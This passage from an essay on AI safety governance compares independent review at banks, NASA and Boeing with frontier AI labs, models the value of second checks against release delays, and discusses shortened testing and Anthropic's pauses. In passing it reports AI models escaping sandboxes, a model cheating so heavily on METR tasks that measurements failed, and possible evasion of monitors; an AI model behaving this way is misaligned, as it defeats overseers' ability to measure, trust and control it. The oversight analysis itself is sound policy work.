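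The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the authorised employees who responded, 39% said they felt undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Those who felt pressure may have been more likely to reply, but many of the people who were supposed to protect the public from Boeing's commercial interests evidently felt pressured by those interests themselves.

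Pressure affected the FAA's own staff too. The House committee found cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's technical experts, including one about protecting the MAX's rudder cables. The FAA also had incomplete information about MCAS, because Boeing had made the software more powerful during development without clearly telling the people certifying it.

Congress responded in 2020 with a law that banned companies from interfering with employees who act for the FAA and gave the agency more say in choosing them. Congress also ordered a review by outside experts, who reported in February 2024 after more than 250 interviews. They found that Boeing had reorganised how these employees were managed and reduced opportunities for interference, but that retaliation was still possible, especially through decisions about salaries and temporary layoffs. They also found a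 disconnect between senior managers and other staff over the company's safety culture.

The FAA delegated checks to Boeing's engineers because they understood the aircraft, and airliners had become extremely safe under various forms of delegation. One of those engineers asked the right question about MCAS, but that didn't oblige anybody to fix the design, and managers with a delivery date influenced the engineers' careers. The lesson for AI companies concerns those two weaknesses, and it doesn't rule out having staff check their own employer's work.

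Certification also had limits that changing who reviewers reported to could not fix. Weeks before the 2024 panel issued its report, the cover over an unused door blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place. Nobody could have found the missing bolts by reviewing the aircraft's design, just as OpenAI couldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack by reviewing models before release.

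### Comparing these industries with AI companies

AI companies differ from all three in ways that affect how much an independent reviewer can do.

| | Banks | NASA's shuttle | Boeing | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known ways to fail | Bad loans, market losses and runs, all with long histories | Mostly physical faults that engineers could test, though they misjudged some | Well-studied mechanical, software and human errors | Partly known; new abilities can bring new dangers |
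| Accident data | Many banks, with daily share prices and regular accounts | Two shuttles lost in 113 flights, plus records of damage from other flights | Millions of flights and a system for reporting faults | A few serious incidents, known largely from the companies' accounts |
| Outside regulator | Examiners can inspect banks and restrict them | NASA largely oversaw itself | The FAA certifies aircraft and can ground them | Reporting and transparency duties; no US certificate needed before release |
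| Speed of change | Individual trades are fast, but many loans last for years | The same basic vehicle for decades | Years to develop an aircraft | New models every few weeks or months |

The FAA's method of checking a design against detailed requirements is hard to copy for AI because the ways an AI model can fail are not known in advance. Engineers can calculate how often a sensor is likely to fail and require a second one, but nobody can calculate how often an AI agent will find a new way out of its sandbox. A certificate from an independent reviewer would therefore be weaker evidence of safety for an AI model than for an aircraft.

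NASA's rules on anomalies and waivers are easier to apply to AI companies, because a reviewer can require an explanation of a strange event without having a complete list of dangers. Under NASA's later approach, a technical authority outside OpenAI's testing team would have decided on June 27 whether the agents' message board was an anomaly and whether the test could continue.

There are only a handful of frontier AI companies and little accident data, so nobody can run the kind of statistical study that researchers ran on banks. Records of near misses could fill part of the gap, since sandbox escapes and monitoring failures are much more common than disasters. But NASA had years of records of foam strikes and took them as reassurance because the shuttle kept returning safely. AI companies could make the same mistake if the people reading the records also want the next model to launch.

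Bank risk officers and Boeing's authorised employees also had a regulator with the power to intervene, which most AI reviewers lack. A bank's risk officer can warn the chief executive that the examiners will object, and the FAA grounded the 737 MAX in the United States for 20 months. Boeing's employees felt pressure even with the FAA behind them, so an AI company's reviewers probably need stronger protection inside the company. An obvious place to start is managers' control over reviewers' pay and layoffs, because the Boeing panel was still worried about such control at Boeing in 2024.

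Separate reviewers find it harder to keep their knowledge current when the product changes quickly. NASA's expertise faded over several years, while the shuttle changed slowly. An AI safety team outside the development organisation, like Google's, could fall behind within a few model releases. A company could reduce that risk by rotating researchers through the review team for a year or two, as long as their next job doesn't depend on the manager whose model they have just reviewed.

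## What a check costs in time

Ten extra days of review would take up nearly a quarter of the cycle at an AI company that releases a model every six weeks, though they would hardly matter to a company that spends years developing an aircraft. The wait is worth it only if the extra reviewers find enough dangerous faults missed by everyone else.

### When two checks miss the same fault

Suppose a model has a serious fault. The developers miss it with probability p, and a second reviewer misses it with probability q. If their mistakes had nothing to do with each other, both would miss it with probability p × q. Correlated error makes a shared miss more likely, so the formula needs another term:

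Probability that both miss = pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

Here r is the correlation between the developers' mistakes and the reviewer's. When r is 0, the reviewer is no more likely to miss a fault the developers missed than one they caught. As r rises, the reviewer misses more of the faults the developers missed, so the second check adds less.

The numbers in this example are invented, because nobody has measured these rates at an AI company. The developers miss 20% of serious faults. A separate reviewer knows the model less well and misses 35%, but shares few of the developers' blind spots, so r is 0.1. An embedded reviewer misses 20%, the same rate as the developers, but thinks much as they do, so r is 0.5.

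| | Separate reviewer | Embedded reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Faults the reviewer misses | 35% | 20% |
| Correlation with the developers' mistakes | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| pq | 0.070 | 0.040 |
| Added by the correlation | 0.019 | 0.080 |
| Faults that both miss | 8.9% | 12% |

The separate reviewer is worse at finding faults but makes the better second check. This advantage is fragile. The embedded design would do better if the embedded reviewer's correlation fell below about 0.31, or if the separate reviewer's rose above about 0.26. The second change could easily happen if the separate reviewer saw only what the developers had written. A company that moves its reviewers to another division and then sends them only reports may therefore get reviewers who know less and still make the developers' mistakes.

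### Adding the delay

Suppose that 5% of models have a serious fault and that separate review takes ten days longer than embedded review. Out of 1,000 models, 50 have a serious fault. Embedded review lets six of them through, and separate review lets through about four and a half. Separate review therefore adds 10,000 days of delay in total and prevents about one and a half dangerous releases. It is worthwhile only if the harm from one such release exceeds about 6,500 times the harm from one day's delay.

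If a day's delay costs $10 million, another invented figure, the harm has to exceed $65 billion. The disasters that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers, with losses in the hundreds of billions, are well above that. California's SB 53 starts to treat damage as catastrophic at $1 billion, which is far below it. For a $1 billion disaster, the embedded reviewer would be the better choice unless a day's delay cost less than about $155,000.

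A company with no second check should be much more willing to wait for one. Adding a separate reviewer to developers who work alone would prevent about 5.5 dangerous releases in 1,000, so a ten-day delay would be worthwhile if the harm from a dangerous release exceeded about 1,800 times the cost of a day's delay. Having any competent second opinion matters much more than whether it comes from separate review or shared responsibility.

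The company and the public would also weigh a delay differently, because the company bears most of the losses from a delay, while other people may bear most of the harm from a bad release. A chief executive who counts only the company's losses could sincerely conclude that a ten-day delay isn't worth it when it clearly is for everyone else.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation starts with a finished model, so it leaves out faults that the embedded reviewer prevents earlier, for example by getting a bad reward removed before training. If embedded staff prevented slightly more than one fault in four, reducing the share of faulty models from 5% to below about 3.7%, their design would let fewer dangerous models through than separate review, with no delay.

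The average delay also leaves out false alarms. If the separate reviewer wrongly held back one in ten safe models for a month, the average would rise by nearly three days.

The effect of a delay on rivals is harder to calculate. A careful company that waits may let a careless one take the lead, and *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. But a delay can also slow rivals. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and could steal the models, so slower American progress would leave them less to copy.

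A company could also limit the risks of waiting. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends pauses in which a company moves its researchers to alignment and product work, then resumes training if no other company pauses. He accepts that companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their competitors, which they don't usually do. These arguments concern pauses much longer than ten days. A single ten-day review probably wouldn't change who leads the industry, although a ten-day review of every model might.

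Finally, people lose something when a useful product arrives late. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease that was cured a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, some delays will lead to deaths, yet he still argues for slowing down. The harm from a day's delay also varies enormously between models. A late coding assistant mostly costs people money. For medical research, a company could reduce the harm by giving researchers early access to a model that it was holding back from everyone else.

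### From months of testing to days

The best-known case of a company shortening its checks comes from a Financial Times report of April 2025. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, but testers of its new o3 model had only days, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) reports that eight people, some OpenAI staff and some outside testers, described the shorter periods. One current tester called the change "reckless" and thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

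Slow tests are the obvious ones to drop when time is short. OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning its models (training them further) to see how much they could help someone build a biological weapon. This fine-tuning takes special data and outside experts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models. It also reported that OpenAI sometimes tested checkpoints, versions saved partway through development. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

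OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models and that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The reply is fair up to a point, because the number of days is a poor measure of testing quality if a computer can run in an hour what used to take a team a month.

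Automated tests cover only what somebody has thought to test for. According to TechBriefly, testers found some of GPT-4's worrying abilities only after two months. A reviewer with a week would probably have missed them, however fast the computers were.

All these accounts rest on one newspaper's mostly anonymous sources, but METR's own statements support part of them. METR received an early checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before its release, according to Longterm Wiki's *METR's GPT-4.5 pre-deployment evaluations*. It then tested o3 "in a relatively short time" with simple tools, and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, as quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

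In the invented example, rushing the separate reviewer would raise the share of faults that reviewer misses. If that share rose from 35% to 60%, the two checks together would miss about 14% of faults, compared with 12% under the embedded design. A company that gives a separate review team only three days may have been better off with embedded review.

By 2026, OpenAI was leaving at least some time between finishing a model and selling it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI said "alpha customers" had GPT-5.2 for several weeks before its December 2025 release. Customer trials are no substitute for a search for dangerous abilities, but safety testers could do that search in the same weeks without delaying the release.

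### Anthropic's six weeks and 14 days

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from that month to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

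The company's other measure was to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, estimated the effects of these steps. Lifland (2026) gave the group's figures in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the day after Amodei's announcement. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) then ran the group's model for forecasting superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

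| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
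| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

A six-week pause delays progress by only a few days because it stops only the big training run. Researchers can keep improving their methods, and the run presumably benefits from those improvements when it starts. Lifland thinks two to three days is a slightly low estimate. The 14-day wait causes more delay because it applies to every new model, but Gould and Bostock explain that researchers can meanwhile keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

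A simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) assumes that six more generations of Claude would be enough for Anthropic to lose control, and that no progress would happen during the 14-day wait for each one. Even with these generous assumptions, the waits add up to only 84 days. Häggström thinks Anthropic should take any chance to delay losing control, whatever its competitors do.

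These estimates are much less certain than they look in a table. Lifland's are medians from wide ranges, and they depend on how quickly AI can automate AI research, which nobody knows. Gould and Bostock used the same group's forecasting model, so their agreement with Lifland doesn't independently confirm his estimates. Lifland also wants AI research paused as soon as possible, and would probably consider any delay of a few weeks too short. But his main point is that a company that postpones one stage of its work and continues the rest loses much less time than the announcement suggests, and that doesn't depend on the exact figures.

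It may lose less money too. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading in a volatile new stock is weak evidence, but there was no sign that investors thought six weeks would be ruinous.

### Which delays buy information

The AI Futures Project measured how far each delay moves a date, which is the right measure if the aim is to give governments and society more time. But a safety check is meant to inform the company's decision, so a short delay can be very valuable if it changes what the company knows before it decides.

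A simple way to tell whether a delay is useful is to ask, before it starts, what result would change the decision and whether anyone will be able to find it. The extra months of testing GPT-4 meet this standard, because testers used them to look for dangerous abilities and found some.

More days would have helped less with METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR wanted to estimate how long a software task could be, measured by the time it takes a person, for the model to complete it in half of its attempts. The model cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating. Counting it as failure gave about 11 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 hours to 11,400. METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement.

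With another month, METR might have built tasks that were harder to cheat on. It still would not have learned whether OpenAI's training was making models behave better or just making them better at evading its monitors, which is a more important question. METR wrote that a traditional pre-release test can't settle this question because answering it requires deep access to the company's internal systems. An outside team could learn more about it in a week with that access than in a year without it.

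Anthropic's six-week delay mostly gives more than 100 engineers time to improve security and monitoring. That work could be valuable even if nobody learns anything new about the model. Anthropic could make the delay more informative by publishing, before January, what has to improve for training to start.

The 14-day wait is more doubtful as a check. Anthropic's commitment, as Häggström quotes it, restricts how researchers use a new model but doesn't promise any tests during those two weeks. The wait works if testers use it to look for misbehaviour and can extend it when they find some, but if no one tests the model, it only adds a delay.

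Two of Anthropic's other steps are easier to defend because they are tied to conditions. It paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and it limited full internal use of one model pending more tests. Public information doesn't show whether the two delays that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) formally requested were also tied to conditions.

### Making the check cheaper

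Reviewers can save the most time by starting before the model is finished. If seven of the ten extra days in the example overlapped with training, only three would delay the launch, and separate review would be worthwhile at about 1,900 times the daily cost instead of 6,500. That saving matters more as release cycles shorten, and shorter cycles were part of Mark Chen's case for merging safety and research at OpenAI.

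Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on the controls and habits around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover all its uses. Reviewers with early access can also examine those at any time. But an early checkpoint may differ from the model that customers get, as OpenAI's critics objected in 2025. Reviewers could do the slow work on checkpoints and then repeat a short set of the most revealing tests on the final version.

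Rules the company fixes in advance, like the launch limits for the hypothetical coding agent, also save days of argument. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes such a rule in detail. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and could then use that version only for safety testing for a minimum number of days. The period would start at ten days and might rise to 90. Because the auditor would hold the fingerprint, the company couldn't test one version and use another.

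The proposal would let training continue during the wait. If training had to stop, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and improvements in their methods would accumulate and arrive all at once afterwards. An auditor could also let a company use a specific version early in an emergency, for example to counter a model that was already causing harm.

A fixed ten-day minimum may be too long for a trivial update and too short for a model with a new kind of ability. The proposal would apply the wait only to models substantially more capable than the last one to complete it, and never to models below a set level of ability.

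Reviewing only the riskier models can change the calculation more than speeding up the reviewers. Suppose the company in the example separately reviews the riskiest ten of every 100 models, and those ten include four of the five with serious faults. The other 90 get only the embedded check. This cuts the extra delay from 1,000 days to 100 and keeps four-fifths of the benefit, so separate review is worthwhile once the harm exceeds about 800 times the cost of a day's delay.

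That depends on putting the right ten models in the group. Developers under pressure to launch will be tempted to call a model routine, just as Meta's product teams could omit a danger they hadn't thought of from a questionnaire. The LessWrong proposal includes a penalty for a developer that first claims a model is exempt and later finds that it isn't. A company could also have its reviewers fully check a few randomly chosen models that were classed as routine, which would take a few days a year and show how often models are misclassified.
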